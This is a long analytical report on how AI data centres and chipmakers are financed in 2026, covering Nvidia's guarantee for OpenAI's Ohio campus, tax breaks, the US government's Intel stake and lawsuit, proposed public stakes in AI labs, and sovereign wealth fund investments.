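OpenAI has found a private guarantor, Nvidia, for its largest project, a planned ten-gigawatt campus in Ohio that would cost more than $500 billion, including chips. In July 2026, OpenAI was negotiating for Nvidia to guarantee about $250 billion. By August, Nvidia had reduced the proposed guarantee to less than $120 billion, according to *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center* (Patrizio, 2026). It then settled on a limit of $105 billion.

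The federal government is still involved, because it controls the site's electricity. *Nvidia in Talks With OpenAI to Guarantee $250 Billion Financing* (Gardizy, Ramkumar and Driebusch, 2026) reports that Japan is funding the power supply under a trade deal and that Lutnick was helping to decide who would get it. Anthropic, Microsoft and Google had also spoken to him about the site. Early access to power can be very valuable to a company with servers waiting for it. If OpenAI pays less for the power than its rivals would have, it is receiving a subsidy in a form other than a grant or loan.

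Data centres still can't claim the chip tax credit, and neither of the bills that Leddy describes would change that. The Congressional Research Service notes that federal tax law has no benefit specifically for data centres. But their owners can use general tax breaks, and AI Now Institute's *Repeal Tax Subsidies Given to AI Firms and Data Center Speculators* objects particularly to 100% bonus depreciation, which lets a company deduct the full cost of its servers from its taxable profit in the first year. At the 21% federal tax rate, a company that buys $26 billion of servers saves $5.5 billion at once instead of about $1.1 billion a year for five years. The total saving is the same, but the company gets it earlier and can invest the money.

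### The rescue that nobody has promised

An implicit guarantee exists when lenders expect the government to rescue a borrower even though it has never promised to. They then charge less interest, which encourages the borrower to take on more debt. If lenders to the $30 billion project believe there is a 30% chance that the government would cover their losses, their expected loss falls from $3.6 billion to about $2.5 billion. If they are right about that chance, taxpayers bear the other $1.1 billion of expected loss, but the government receives no fee and records no cost in its budget.

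Those who think AI companies already have an implicit guarantee point out how closely the companies' debts are connected. Warren argues that OpenAI's deals with its partners may have created "systemic risk to the U.S. economy", and that the company is preparing the ground for a bailout. If a big AI lab stopped paying its bills, its cloud providers and the owners of its data centres might be unable to repay their own lenders. Nvidia, Broadcom and Alphabet have together promised up to about $230 billion to back other companies' obligations, so they could lose money too. Some of the lenders are insurers and pension funds, which governments are reluctant to let fail. A government that regards AI as essential to national security would have another reason to step in.

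Albergotti (2025), in *Why OpenAI won’t need a government bailout*, replies that there is no parallel between technology companies and banks. Failure is normal in Silicon Valley, whereas a bank's failure can spread very quickly because depositors can withdraw their money in a day. A data centre still works after its owner goes bankrupt, so another company can buy and run it. Altman similarly said that the economy "would be fine" without OpenAI, according to techpartner.news' *OpenAI does not 'want government guarantees' for massive AI data center buildout*.

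The US government rescued General Motors and Chrysler during the financial crisis, so the comparison with banks doesn't settle whether it would rescue AI companies. Sacks's refusal doesn't settle this either, because ruling out a rescue is easy while companies can still borrow, and a later president facing a recession could change the policy.

Lenders' interest rates are better evidence of whether they expect a federal rescue. Gardizy and colleagues report that Nvidia's backing would let the Ohio developer borrow on better terms, because OpenAI has no investment-grade credit rating. If lenders were confident of a federal rescue, Nvidia's guarantee would add little. In Anthropic's chip lease, the lenders without Broadcom's backing charged 8.5%, so they also seem to have seen a real risk of loss.

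It therefore seems unlikely that any single AI lab has a strong implicit guarantee. It is more plausible that the government would rescue the lab's lenders, especially if several large borrowers failed at once. It could protect insurers or keep data centres running while the labs' shareholders lost everything. Regulators could make a rescue less likely by limiting how much banks and insurers lend to companies that depend on the same few labs.

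### State and local tax breaks

Data centres get most of their targeted tax breaks from state and local governments. States often exempt servers from sales tax, and local governments may reduce property taxes for decades. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Tax Subsidy Efforts Amount to Silicon Valley Socialism* (2025), a commentary by the law professor Andrew Leahey, reports that data centres in Texas, Nevada, Ohio and Wisconsin also routinely get cheap land and discounted electricity. Other customers may then pay more for power, while school districts lose tax revenue.

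A sales tax exemption costs a state a lot of money when a data centre keeps replacing its servers. At a rate of 6%, exempting the $26 billion of servers and networking in a one-gigawatt site costs about $1.6 billion. If the equipment lasts five and a half years, the state gives up roughly $280 million a year. If the site had 300 permanent staff, a number chosen only for illustration, the exemption would cost nearly $1 million per job each year. Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, gave up $928 million through its exemption in the 2023 fiscal year, according to the state legislature's audit commission.

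A state that exempts data centre equipment from tax loses revenue only if the data centre would have come without the exemption. Most states offer one, so a state that ended its own might lose data centres to a neighbour. But if every state offers the same exemption, it does little to attract data centres to any of them, and they all lose revenue. Property tax breaks are easier to defend because, even after a large reduction, a data centre may bring in far more tax than the farmland it replaced.

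Leahey would require companies that receive public support to disclose all their overlapping tax deals and to repay some of the money if they don't deliver the promised jobs. AI Now wants Congress to bar data centres from state and local tax incentives altogether.

Voters in some places have gone further, siding against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure on the subject in November 2026. CNBC counted 41 measures in ten states, and the news site Capital B reported that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. The measures would restrict construction, so they are only indirect evidence of voters' views on tax breaks. Opponents worried about utility bills, water use and air pollution, and developers may have to address those concerns before a tax break can help them.

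## Government as shareholder

A government that buys shares in a company instead of giving it a grant owns part of the company and can sell that stake if the company does well. Governments buy shares for three main reasons: to get something built or influence how a company builds it, to rescue a company that would otherwise fail, and to earn taxpayers a return.

These aims can conflict. The subsidy in a share purchase is the amount by which the government overpays:

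subsidy = money paid − market value of the shares received

When a government buys shares in a company, it subsidises the company by whatever it pays above the market price. If it pays $1 billion for shares worth $600 million, the subsidy is $400 million. A purchase at the market price can change what the company builds only if private investors wouldn't have bought the shares, or if the government uses its voting rights. A lower price is better for taxpayers but helps the company less. The US government paid less than the market price in its best-known purchase, of nearly a tenth of the chipmaker Intel.

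### What Intel agreed to

By late 2024, Intel had won up to $7.8 billion of CHIPS Act grants and about $3.2 billion under Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the US military and intelligence services. The Trump administration froze the remaining payments in March 2025 so that it could seek new terms, according to TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (2026). Intel had received about $2.2 billion by then. On 7 August, President Trump demanded that Intel's new chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his ties to China. Tan visited the White House four days later, and on 22 August Intel announced a deal with these terms:

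- Intel would issue 433.3 million new shares to the government at $20.47 each, for $8.9 billion.
- The money would come from grants that Intel had already won, $5.7 billion from the CHIPS Act and $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave.
- The government would have no board seat and no right to inside information, and it would vote with Intel's board on most matters.
- For five years, the government could buy about 5% more of Intel at $20 a share, but only if Intel stopped owning at least 51% of its foundry business. A right like this, to buy new shares at a fixed price, is called a warrant.
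- The government would give up its rights to reclaim the $2.2 billion it had already paid and to share in the profits from those projects.

*Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (Paisner, 2026), filed in a lawsuit over the deal, gives the exact grant amounts as $5.695 billion and $3.174 billion. Their total divided by the number of shares is $20.47, so the price probably came from the size of the stake Trump wanted rather than from a valuation of Intel. The 9.9% in Intel's announcement is the number of new shares as a percentage of the shares that already existed. After Intel issued the new shares, the government owned about 9.0% of the company.

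### Little influence over what Intel builds

The shares gave the government almost no formal say in Intel's investments. If anything, the government's promise to vote with the board strengthens Intel's managers. If all shares are voted and the government backs the board with its 9%, shareholders who want new directors need about 55% of the remaining votes to win.

The warrant is the only term that directly limits what Intel can do. If Intel doesn't keep its foundry, the government can buy 240.5 million shares for $4.8 billion. With Intel trading at about $60, those shares are worth $14.4 billion, and the difference of more than $9 billion would come from Intel's other shareholders, whose shares would be worth less. When the parties signed in 2025, the share price was about $25 and the difference was only $1.2 billion, so Intel now has a much stronger reason to keep its foundry.

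But the warrant does not require Intel to invest in its foundry. Intel could keep 51% and postpone new fabs without triggering the warrant. It could also block a sale to an owner better able to run the business. The warrant expires in August 2030, the year Intel expects to open its delayed Ohio fab.

The deal also brought Intel little money that it hadn't already won. Intel did get the CHIPS Act part sooner and without having to finish particular projects, which helps a company short of cash. But that requirement was the government's main way of tying its money to construction. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes*, points out that the grants came with conditions that the shares lack.

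Analysts told Reuters at the time that the money would not be enough for Intel's contract chipmaking to flourish, according to Slashdot's *Intel's New Funding Came From Already-Awarded Grants. So What Happens Next?*. A new foundry needs committed customers at least as much as cash. The government might help find them, since a Commerce Department lawyer told Intel to consider the value of having the administration on its side, including with customers. If officials persuaded American chip designers to order from Intel, its fabs would be fuller and its engineers would get more practice. But the designers might be accepting worse chips to please the government, in which case their orders would be weak evidence of how good Intel's process was.

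### Was it a rescue?

Intel was in trouble. It lost $16.6 billion in a single quarter of 2024, and in July 2025 it slowed construction in Ohio to match demand. The US government had bought shares in struggling companies before, most recently during the 2008 financial crisis. But Michigan Public (2025) notes that there was no acute economic crisis or war in 2025, and attributes the Intel deal to competition with China and the race for AI.

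The government released money to Intel that it had been holding back, whereas a rescue normally puts new money into a company that can't get it elsewhere. This relieved a cash shortage that the government had helped to cause. By the end of June 2025, Intel was waiting for $850 million it had requested for completed work. Nvidia later bought a large stake in Intel, so at least one private investor was willing to invest, although the government's involvement may have encouraged it.

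The better argument for the stake is that the government wanted to stop Intel from abandoning its foundry. Intel describes itself as the only company that both develops and makes leading-edge logic chips in the United States. If it stopped, the country would depend on TSMC's and Samsung's American plants, and on process development in Taiwan and South Korea. The warrant offers some protection by making an exit more expensive, but the government could probably have asked for the warrant alone.

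### A large gain on paper

Taxpayers have done very well so far, though much less well than in the summer of 2026. Multiplying the government's 433.3 million shares by Intel's share price gives:

| Date | Share price | Value of the stake |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025, price paid | $20.47 | $8.9 billion |
| 22 June 2026, record close | $140.94 | $61.1 billion |
| Late July 2026 | About $97 | $42 billion |
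| 30 October 2026, during trading | $65.70 | $28.5 billion |
| 27 November 2026 | $57.40 | $24.9 billion |
| 2 December 2026, morning | $59.68 | $25.9 billion |

The June and October prices come from Morningstar's *Intel Down Over 28%, on Track for Record Percent Decrease* (2026), and the December price from Moadel's *Intel Is Down 58% From Its 52-Week High* (2026). Roytburg reports that about a third of the government's shares were in escrow in July, held by a third party until Intel met milestones under the Secure Enclave programme.

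At the December price, the stake was worth $17 billion more than the government paid. The whole $25.9 billion could fairly be counted as profit, since the government had already promised Intel the grants, but only if Intel would have met every condition for receiving them. Either way, part of the gain came from Intel's other shareholders, who lost about $2.1 billion on the first day because the government paid $8.9 billion for a stake that Trump valued at about $11 billion.

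The rest of the gain depends on Intel's share price, which has moved mostly for reasons that have little to do with its foundry or with whether the United States will have a second leading-edge one. 凤凰网's *英特尔股价暴跌29%创数十年最差表现 美国政府持股价值蒸发120亿美元* (2026), citing CNBC, attributes the rise of about 150% in the first ten months of 2026 mainly to demand for CPUs, the ordinary processors that AI agents use heavily. On 30 October the shares fell 29%, cutting the value of the government's stake by about $12 billion, after Intel forecast weak results because of a halted factory in Israel and a slow market for personal computers.

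Moadel reports that AMD's shares had risen 115% in 2026 by early December, compared with 62% for Intel's. The government would have earned a higher return over that period from AMD shares, but buying them would have done nothing for domestic production, because AMD owns no factories and gets its most advanced chips from TSMC.

A government can also raise the value of its own shares at the expense of others. If investors expect officials to send customers to Intel, or to put tariffs on its rivals' chips, Intel's share price will rise before it makes any more wafers. Part of that gain would reflect expected losses to other companies and their customers.

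The profit is good evidence that the government bought its Intel shares at a low price, but very weak evidence that the purchase was good industrial policy. To judge the policy, one would need to know how many more advanced wafers Intel can make for outside customers because of the purchase. Even at a loss, the purchase could have been good policy if the foundry made the country's chip supply more secure.

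### The lawsuit over the Intel shares

Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder, sued Intel's directors and the Commerce Department in March 2026, asking the court to cancel the government's shares. He argues that no law allows the department to take them, and that Intel got nothing meaningful in return because it had already earned the grants or had a right to them. He also says that the directors gave in to threats and benefit personally, since the government has to vote for the board's nominees.

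Newly unsealed documents from the case, which WIRED reported in November and Stan (2026) summarises in *‘Rejection will have consequences’*, support part of his account. David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, told Intel's finance chief not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation", according to Intel's notes of the call. Shapiro said that Trump expected to announce the deal that Friday. He accepted that the board could refuse but said, according to a summary for the directors, that "rejection will have consequences" he couldn't predict. The board's minutes call the proposed economic terms "not, in their current form, attractive to the company". The directors approved the deal two days later.

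Intel's lawyers say the board did negotiate and won better terms, including the immediate release of the grants. The Justice Department, which represents Commerce in the case, says the CHIPS Act explicitly permits this kind of deal, according to TechSpot. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has given a friendlier account of how the deal began, saying in a video described by CTech that Tan told him he didn't want billions of dollars in handouts.

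The documents are strong evidence that the government pressured Intel, but they don't settle whether Intel got anything for its shares. Intel had to finish projects to qualify for most of the CHIPS Act money, and it was already slowing one of the largest. If Intel would have missed milestones worth $2 billion, for example, the deal gave it that $2 billion, plus the benefit of getting the rest early. The Secure Enclave money still depends on milestones, so the deal improved Intel's position there much less. Trump has made the government's defence harder by writing that the United States paid "ZERO" for the shares.

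The deal's legality is also unsettled. When Intel announced it, the company warned investors that a court or Congress could later find all or part of it "unauthorized, void or voidable". Senator Todd Young, who drafted the foundation of the CHIPS Act, has said the law was never intended to have the government take a major stake in Intel or any other big company.

The case began in a Delaware state court and moved to the federal court there in April, according to Justia's *Paisner v. Tan et al* (2026). In May, Intel and the government asked Judge Richard Andrews to dismiss it, and he is due to hold a hearing on 10 December. A judge deciding a motion to dismiss generally assumes that the facts the plaintiff alleges are true and considers whether they would amount to a violation of the law. If the case survives the motion, Paisner will still have to prove those facts. If he wins and the court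 cancels the shares, taxpayers will have paid Intel's grants without receiving a stake, roughly as Congress intended in 2022.

The D&O Diary's *Intel Derivative Suit Tests Governance Implications of Government Equity Stakes* (2026) reports that Intel at first refused Paisner's request for its records, saying he had no credible basis for suspecting wrongdoing. If Paisner had stopped there, as most shareholders would have, the public might not have learned how the government obtained its largest stake.

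### Thirty-nine deals and no public ledger

The Trump administration has taken shares, or something similar, in many companies besides Intel. In late July 2026, Roytburg counted 30 such deals, worth about $26.7 billion. They include a $400 million investment in the rare-earth miner MP Materials and a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which came with the company's sale to Japan's Nippon Steel. Intel's $8.9 billion equals a third of the total.

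Days later, the Commerce Department announced new minority stakes in seven chip companies, which would receive up to $874 million in total (Nazzaro, 2026, *Commerce Department quietly announces 7 new equity stakes in private companies*). GlobalFoundries would get up to $300 million, Kepler up to $245 million and Multibeam up to $140 million, with the rest going to equipment makers. Together with two further Defense Department deals, these brought the total to 39 deals worth $27.7 billion by 30 July, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' count (Hillman, 2026, *Washington's Growing Portfolio*).

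The seven companies had signed letters of intent, which come before a final award. Roytburg describes nine stakes in quantum computing companies, all announced in one week, as closer to outline terms than to finished contracts. Commerce has since finalised awards to several quantum and power-chip companies, so valuing the government's actual holdings means checking each deal.

The US government's shareholdings are difficult to track because no government body publishes a complete list. The stakes are spread over the Commerce, Defense and Energy departments and the Development Finance Corporation (DFC), a federal agency that invests mainly in developing countries. Intel has to report its government shareholder in public filings, but private companies such as xLight, a laser developer in which the government took a $150 million stake, file no such reports. Budget documents record the purchase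 price of shares but not later gains, so none of them showed the increase in the value of the Intel stake from $8.9 billion to $42 billion.

In practice, think tanks track these deals. In addition to Hillman's tracker, the Cato Institute's *Government Ownership Dashboard* (2026) lists each deal with its terms and any source documents. The two are useful checks on each other because Cato opposes government ownership, while several of Hillman's colleagues support it under better rules. But neither can list terms that the government and the company keep secret.

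The Troubled Asset Relief Program, the rescue programme of 2008, had much closer supervision. Congress created a special inspector general who reported every quarter, set up an oversight panel and had its own auditors check the accounts. Even so, the inspector general complained in 2009 that taxpayers weren't hearing what companies did with the money.

### Shares or grants?

Cato publishes its dashboard as part of a series called "Restoring Free Enterprise", which presents American free enterprise as under attack. Libertarians object to state shareholding mainly because of the incentives it creates. Private shareholders want the company to make money, while a government also wants jobs in particular states, good headlines and the gratitude of companies it has helped. Managers who depend on the government may build a fab where a senator wants it, or keep a failing project going because closing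 it would embarrass the president. Competitors suffer too, because the government sets the rules for them while owning shares in their rival.

The Intel deal gives this objection some support. Trump publicly attacked Tan but praised him after they met, and Intel then gave the government shares on terms its board disliked. Other companies could conclude that a signed grant agreement is safe only until the next administration. If they expect the government to reopen its contracts, they will value its promises less, and the same amount of grant money will buy less construction in future.

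Supporters of equity don't necessarily defend that deal. Taylor-Kale (2026), in *Trump administration’s dealing in companies is on shaky ground*, welcomes the lawsuit but thinks it would be unwise to reject equity because of "messy execution". Taylor-Kale, an assistant secretary of defence under President Biden, argues that private investors can leave gaps in expensive industries that matter for defence. Her example is rare-earth magnets. The United States was the main producer in the 1990s and now depends on China.

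Shares have the practical advantage of giving a struggling company capital without adding to its fixed payments. The extra capital also makes its lenders safer. In *The Shareholder State*, Crebo-Rediker (2026) argues that the United States should use equity strategically, as part of a wider effort to build commercially viable supply chains.

Suppose a chip start-up has a one in five chance of being worth $2 billion and will otherwise be worth nothing, so its expected value is $400 million. If the government pays $100 million for a 15% stake, the stake has an expected value of $60 million and the remaining $40 million is a subsidy. A $100 million grant would cost taxpayers the full amount. For the same expected cost, the government can therefore support more companies by buying shares than by giving grants, provided its stakes aren't so large that no subsidy remains.

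That last condition is hard to meet when officials also want to boast about the price. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, said the stakes in the seven chip companies would improve taxpayers' return. That argument is reasonable for small equipment makers that have few other sources of money, but less convincing for GlobalFoundries. Abu Dhabi's Mubadala owns most of that company, which could sell shares to private investors if it needed $300 million. The US government would be a junior partner of a foreign state in a company that no longer tries to make leading-edge chips.

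Shares seem better than grants for a young company with a promising process but no easy access to capital. If the government wants a project mainly for security and the project may never make a profit, shares would be worth little, and the government would be more honest to give a grant with strict conditions. In either case, it should have clear legal authority. Taylor-Kale says that Congress has allowed only a handful of agencies, such as the DFC, to hold equity, and wants Congress to define when others may do so.

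### Free shares in AI companies

The idea of government stakes has since spread from chipmakers to AI labs. In April 2026, OpenAI published a proposal for a Public Wealth Fund that would give citizens a stake in the growth from AI. It later reportedly offered the US government 5% of the company. By July, a government stake in OpenAI was a serious enough possibility to be the subject of a podcast episode, *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* (Patterson and Mallaby, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a bill for a 50% public stake in leading AI companies.

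The best argument for such a fund is that AI may shift income from workers to the owners of AI companies. People who own no shares could then lose wages and gain nothing from the companies that replaced them. A public stake would work as a kind of insurance because it would rise in value in that situation. If AI disappointed, the stake would be worth little, but workers would also need it less.

Payments to the public from a government stake in an AI company would be modest unless the stake were very large. Suppose the company is worth $1 trillion and the United States has 340 million people. A 5% stake would be worth $50 billion, or about $147 per person. If the fund holding the stake paid out 4% of its value a year, each person would get about $6 a year. A 50% stake would pay each person about $59 a year. To replace a meaningful part of anyone's wages, the fund would have to own large stakes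 in many companies, or AI companies would have to become far more valuable.

Free shares would also do nothing to pay for data centres. A company receives money for construction only when somebody buys new shares from it:

| What happens | Who receives cash | New money for data centres? |
|---|---|---|
| Government buys new shares from the company | The company | Yes |
| Government buys shares from an existing investor | The investor | No |
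| Company gives new shares to the government | Nobody | No |
| Existing investors donate their shares | Nobody | No |
| Government later sells its shares | The government | No |

At $40 billion per gigawatt, a government that paid $50 billion for new shares would give the company enough cash for about 1.25 gigawatts. If the company gave the same shares away, ownership would shift from existing shareholders to the public, but the company would have no more money to spend on computing. The transfer may still be worthwhile as a way of sharing wealth.

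Giving shares to the government might even reduce construction, if investors feared that it would later take more and wanted a higher return to cover the risk. A voluntary gift of 5% shouldn't worry them much, but a compulsory transfer of 50% could well do so. In theory, even taking half of a company's existing shares needn't discourage new investment if it happened only once, because later investors would pay less for each share and could still earn a normal return.

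A company could also have selfish reasons to offer shares. If giving away 5% reduced the chance of a compulsory 50% transfer by ten percentage points, the gift would roughly pay for itself. The gift might also bring friendlier treatment from regulators, which would be very valuable to a company with as many plans as OpenAI.

Trump would probably find free shares attractive. After the Intel deal, he said that Tan had come in wanting to keep his job and "ended up giving us $10 billion". His economic adviser Kevin Hassett called the Intel stake "like a down payment on a sovereign wealth fund". David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout in November 2025. He objected to taxpayers paying for a company's mistakes, and free shares cost taxpayers nothing at first. But his promise would be harder to keep if the public owned part of an AI lab, because the lab's failure would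 be a loss for every citizen's fund and the pressure for a rescue would grow.

### When the regulator owns shares

A government that owns part of a company has a financial reason to regulate it less strictly. Suppose a new safety rule would delay an AI company's next model and cut the company's value by $40 billion. The government would lose $2 billion with a 5% stake and $20 billion with a 50% stake. The rule might still be well worth having, but the loss would appear in the next report of the fund that holds the stake, and nobody would see any accident the rule had prevented.

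The government already has a similar conflict through taxes. It collects 21% of American companies' taxable profits, so it loses revenue whenever a rule makes an industry less profitable. But the tax also covers competitors, whereas a stake in one company gives the government a reason to favour that company over its rivals, which may be the more serious problem.

The Commerce Department has a potential conflict of interest because it holds the government's Intel shares, decides on CHIPS Act grants for Intel's competitors and administers export controls on chips. A $10 rise in Intel's share price adds $4.3 billion to the value of the department's stake. A competitor that applies for money or an export licence is therefore applying to one of Intel's largest shareholders, and can't be sure that officials will treat it fairly, even if they do.

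Officials can also have personal conflicts of interest. Roytburg reports that accounts in Trump's name began buying Intel shares in March 2026. Nobody has alleged insider trading, and the White House says his children manage the trust that holds his assets. But a president who can help Intel and gains when its share price rises has a conflict of interest, whoever places the orders.

Giving up voting rights, as the government nearly did at Intel, limits meddling in the company's decisions. It is only a partial remedy, because the government still gains when the share price rises and can still influence that price through tariffs, contracts and licences. Moving the shares to an independent fund would help more, especially if the fund's managers had fixed terms and couldn't discuss its holdings with regulators. But American presidents have recently been willing to dismiss the heads of independent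 agencies, so such a fund might be less independent than its founding law intended.

The fund could also hold shares in every large AI company in proportion to each company's value. It would then have no reason to favour OpenAI over Anthropic or Google. But it would still profit from weak regulation of the whole industry, and a 50% stake in every leading lab would make that conflict of interest about as bad as it could be.

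A fixed date for selling the shares would limit how long the conflict lasts. It would work reasonably well for the Intel stake, because the government could keep the foundry warrant and sell the rest. It would defeat the purpose of a citizens' fund, which needs to hold its shares for decades.

Whether or not Congress supports government ownership, it could require a public list of every stake, with its price and terms, and create an inspector general like the one it set up in 2008. Taylor-Kale also wants rules that outlaw conflicts of interest and prevent political patronage. In July 2026, Congress was considering whether to give the president formal authority to take stakes under the Defense Production Act, which would have been a good time to add these safeguards.

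For AI labs, a tax on profits would probably be better than a public shareholding. It would raise money from every profitable company, including those that never offered the government a share, and it wouldn't give regulators a reason to favour particular companies. Its main weakness is that a fast-growing lab can become very valuable years before it reports a taxable profit, while shares would let the public benefit from that growth earlier. Public ownership is somewhat easier to justify for foundries, since the government has fewer safety decisions to make about them, but it would still be sensible for a different department to hold the shares than the one that awards the grants.

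## Sovereign wealth funds as investors in AI

Sovereign wealth funds were buying into AI companies well before anyone proposed a US public stake in OpenAI. IE University's *Sovereign Wealth Funds 2026* (2026) counts 109 of these funds, which together hold about $15.1 trillion. That is more than the $10.3 trillion Van Nieuwerburgh projects for the whole US buildout, but most of it is already invested in other shares, bonds and property. The funds supply a fairly small part of AI investment.

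### Where the money comes from

Norway, Kuwait, Qatar and Abu Dhabi have built their funds mainly from oil and gas income. Singapore, which has neither oil nor gas, has two large funds. GIC invests reserves that the government built up largely through budget surpluses, and Temasek began in 1974 with the state's shares in local companies. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF) receives cash and company shares from the government and also borrows.

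A fund's value changes each year like this:

value next year = value now × (1 + return) + new money − withdrawals

A sovereign fund can hold an asset for decades if the government keeps its withdrawals small, because the fund usually owes nothing on a fixed date. By contrast, a bank has to repay its depositors on demand, and a pension fund has to pay pensions every month. Norway's government aims to spend only its fund's expected return after inflation, about 3% a year. That is about $63 billion on the $2.1 trillion the fund held in March 2026. The fund can usually cover this from oil income, dividends and interest without selling anything in a hurry.

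### Saving or development

A fund with a savings mandate invests income that will run out, such as oil revenue, to build wealth for later generations. It invests mostly abroad, partly because local businesses tend to do badly when the oil price falls. A fund with a development mandate tries to develop domestic industries and may accept a lower return to do so. If it puts $10 billion into a project that earns 5% when similarly risky investments earn 9% elsewhere, the state gives up $400 million a year.

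Most large funds fall somewhere between the two. The table runs roughly from saving to development.

| Fund | Main source of money | Mandate | Examples in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway's Government Pension Fund Global | Oil and gas | Saving, entirely abroad | Shares in listed technology companies |
| GIC, Singapore | Government reserves | Saving, mostly abroad | Anthropic, Databricks, Equinix data centres |
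| Kuwait Investment Authority | Oil | Saving, plus a reserve for the budget | Helix |
| Qatar Investment Authority | Gas | Saving, with some domestic development | Anthropic, xAI, a venture with Brookfield |
| Temasek, Singapore | State companies | Commercial return, with large holdings at home | Databricks, Anthropic, chip start-ups |
| MGX, Abu Dhabi | Mubadala, the technology group G42, outside investors | Return, plus a national role in AI | Stargate, OpenAI, Aligned |
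| PIF, Saudi Arabia | State assets, government transfers, debt | Development and return | Humain |

PIF is the clearest example of a development fund among the seven. It made 20 direct investments between July 2024 and December 2025, 11 of them in Saudi projects or joint ventures. Temasek, by contrast, has shifted towards investing abroad. Global direct investments grew from 8% of its portfolio in 2004 to 36% in 2025, although Singaporean companies still made up 41%.

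MGX, which Mubadala and G42 launched in 2024, invests mostly abroad, but its deals also give Abu Dhabi a position in an industry that the emirate wants to build at home. Reports often give its size as $50 billion, but IE University treats that figure as a target that includes borrowed money and other investors' capital, so the full amount shouldn't be counted as public savings.

The boundary between the mandates is also shifting. In *Geopolitical shifts drive sovereign funds towards national priorities, study finds*, George quotes Javier Capapé, the editor of the IE study, as saying that governments increasingly use these funds to carry out national strategies. A fund that follows a national strategy can still make money, but if its returns are poor, outsiders have trouble telling whether the cause was bad luck or the pursuit of a political goal.

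American public pension funds are a borderline case of sovereign wealth funds. CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, has more than $500 billion and owns shares in Nvidia and the big cloud companies. Like Canada's CPP Investments, it has to put its members first, but taxpayers share the risk because public employers have to contribute more if the investments fall short. Alaska's Permanent Fund, by contrast, is a sovereign wealth fund that invests oil money.

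### Buying shares: GIC and Anthropic

Sovereign funds invest in AI mainly by buying shares in AI companies, buying or building data centres, and setting up AI companies at home. GIC, for example, bought shares in Anthropic in three funding rounds, each a sale of new shares to a group of investors at an agreed price.

| Date | Raised from all investors | Value of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion |
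| February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion |
| May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion |
| November 2026, stock market listing | $81 billion | $1.5 trillion |

Qatar's fund joined the first round. In February, GIC (2026) announced that it had co-led the second round with the investment firm Coatue. MGX also took part in that round, according to The National's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public after 965bn valuation* (2026). In May, GIC (2026) named itself as one of six co-leaders of the third round and listed MGX and Temasek among the other significant investors. Of the $65 billion raised in the third round, $15 billion came from investments that others had already promised, so the new money was slightly less than the headline figure.

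None of these totals shows what a sovereign fund paid. The only public figure for GIC's share comes from Le Fil IA's *Comment Notable Capital, GIC et Baillie Gifford ont massivement misé sur Anthropic* (2026), an AI-written French summary of a TechCrunch article. The summary reports that GIC invested more than $4.5 billion over the three rounds, for about 1% of Anthropic after the listing. The two numbers are at least consistent, since $4.5 billion would have bought 2.5% of the company at the first round's price and 0.5% at the third's.

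On that figure, GIC supplied about 4% of the $108 billion that Anthropic raised in the three rounds. If Anthropic had spent all of GIC's money on computing, it could have bought roughly a ninth of a gigawatt. GIC has done very well, because a 1% stake would be worth $15 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. It paid a similar price to the private investors in those rounds, so Singapore doesn't seem to have subsidised Anthropic.

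Anthropic probably didn't need GIC's money either. The Business Times' *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion* (2026) reports that the company sold its shares at $83 when it listed, above the $70 to $78 it had first suggested. IE University argues that private venture and pension funds can no longer fund the largest AI rounds alone. The Anthropic rounds support this only weakly, because a company with so many willing buyers could surely have replaced 4% of them.

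### Buying data centres: Aligned and Helix

In July 2026, MGX, BlackRock's subsidiary Global Infrastructure Partners (GIP) and the AI Infrastructure Partnership (AIP) completed their purchase of Aligned Data Centers, an American developer with 51 campuses. AIP is an investment group that MGX had helped BlackRock and Microsoft to found. GIP led the deal and MGX invested alongside it, according to Bloomberg's *BlackRock’s GIP Buys Aligned Data Centers in $40 Billion Bet* (2025).

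The $40 billion reported for Aligned is its enterprise value, which is the value of its shares plus its debts, minus its cash. The buyers paid less than that for the shares, and Aligned Data Centers (2026) doesn't give any buyer's contribution. AIP hopes to invest as much as $100 billion, using $30 billion of equity and borrowing the rest. With the same mix, the three buyers would have needed about $12 billion of equity for Aligned, only part of it from MGX. MGX may also have contributed through AIP, and so may Kuwait and Temasek, which joined AIP after its launch.

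The price also covers a lot of capacity that Aligned hasn't built. The company has 6.4 gigawatts of "operational and planned capacity". Epoch AI puts the cost of land, buildings and power equipment at $12 billion per gigawatt, so finished sites of that size would cost about $77 billion. Tenants supply the servers, which cost more than twice as much as the sites.

The $40 billion purchase of Aligned did not itself pay for any construction, because the money for the shares went to the previous owners, funds run by Macquarie Asset Management and their co-investors. The buyers separately promised $5 billion to expand Aligned. If Aligned borrowed against that in the proportion AIP plans, it could spend nearly $17 billion, enough to build about 1.4 gigawatts of data centres, not including the computers. A total of new AI investment should therefore include the $5 billion and whatever Aligned borrows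 to spend with it, but not the $40 billion.

Kuwait's deal is more clearly about new construction. In June 2026, KKR announced Helix Digital Infrastructure, which will develop data centres, power plants and fibre networks for the big cloud companies. The Kuwait Investment Authority, Nvidia and the power company Vistra joined KKR as founding investors. They and others have committed more than $10 billion, though Kuwait's share is not public and much of the money may not be invested for years. Middle East AI News' *KKR & Kuwait launch $10 billion AI infrastructure venture* also describes two earlier Kuwaiti commitments to AI infrastructure, in June and November 2025.

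Helix's founders have different interests. Nvidia will help Helix install its systems, and Vistra will be the preferred supplier of power. KKR warns in its announcement that investors may get priority in selling goods and services to Helix. Nvidia could therefore profit from selling chips to Helix's sites even if Helix earned little, whereas Kuwait depends on the return on its investment. A sovereign fund in that position needs a say over Helix's contracts with the other investors, and KKR doesn't mention one in the announcement.

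### Building at home: Humain

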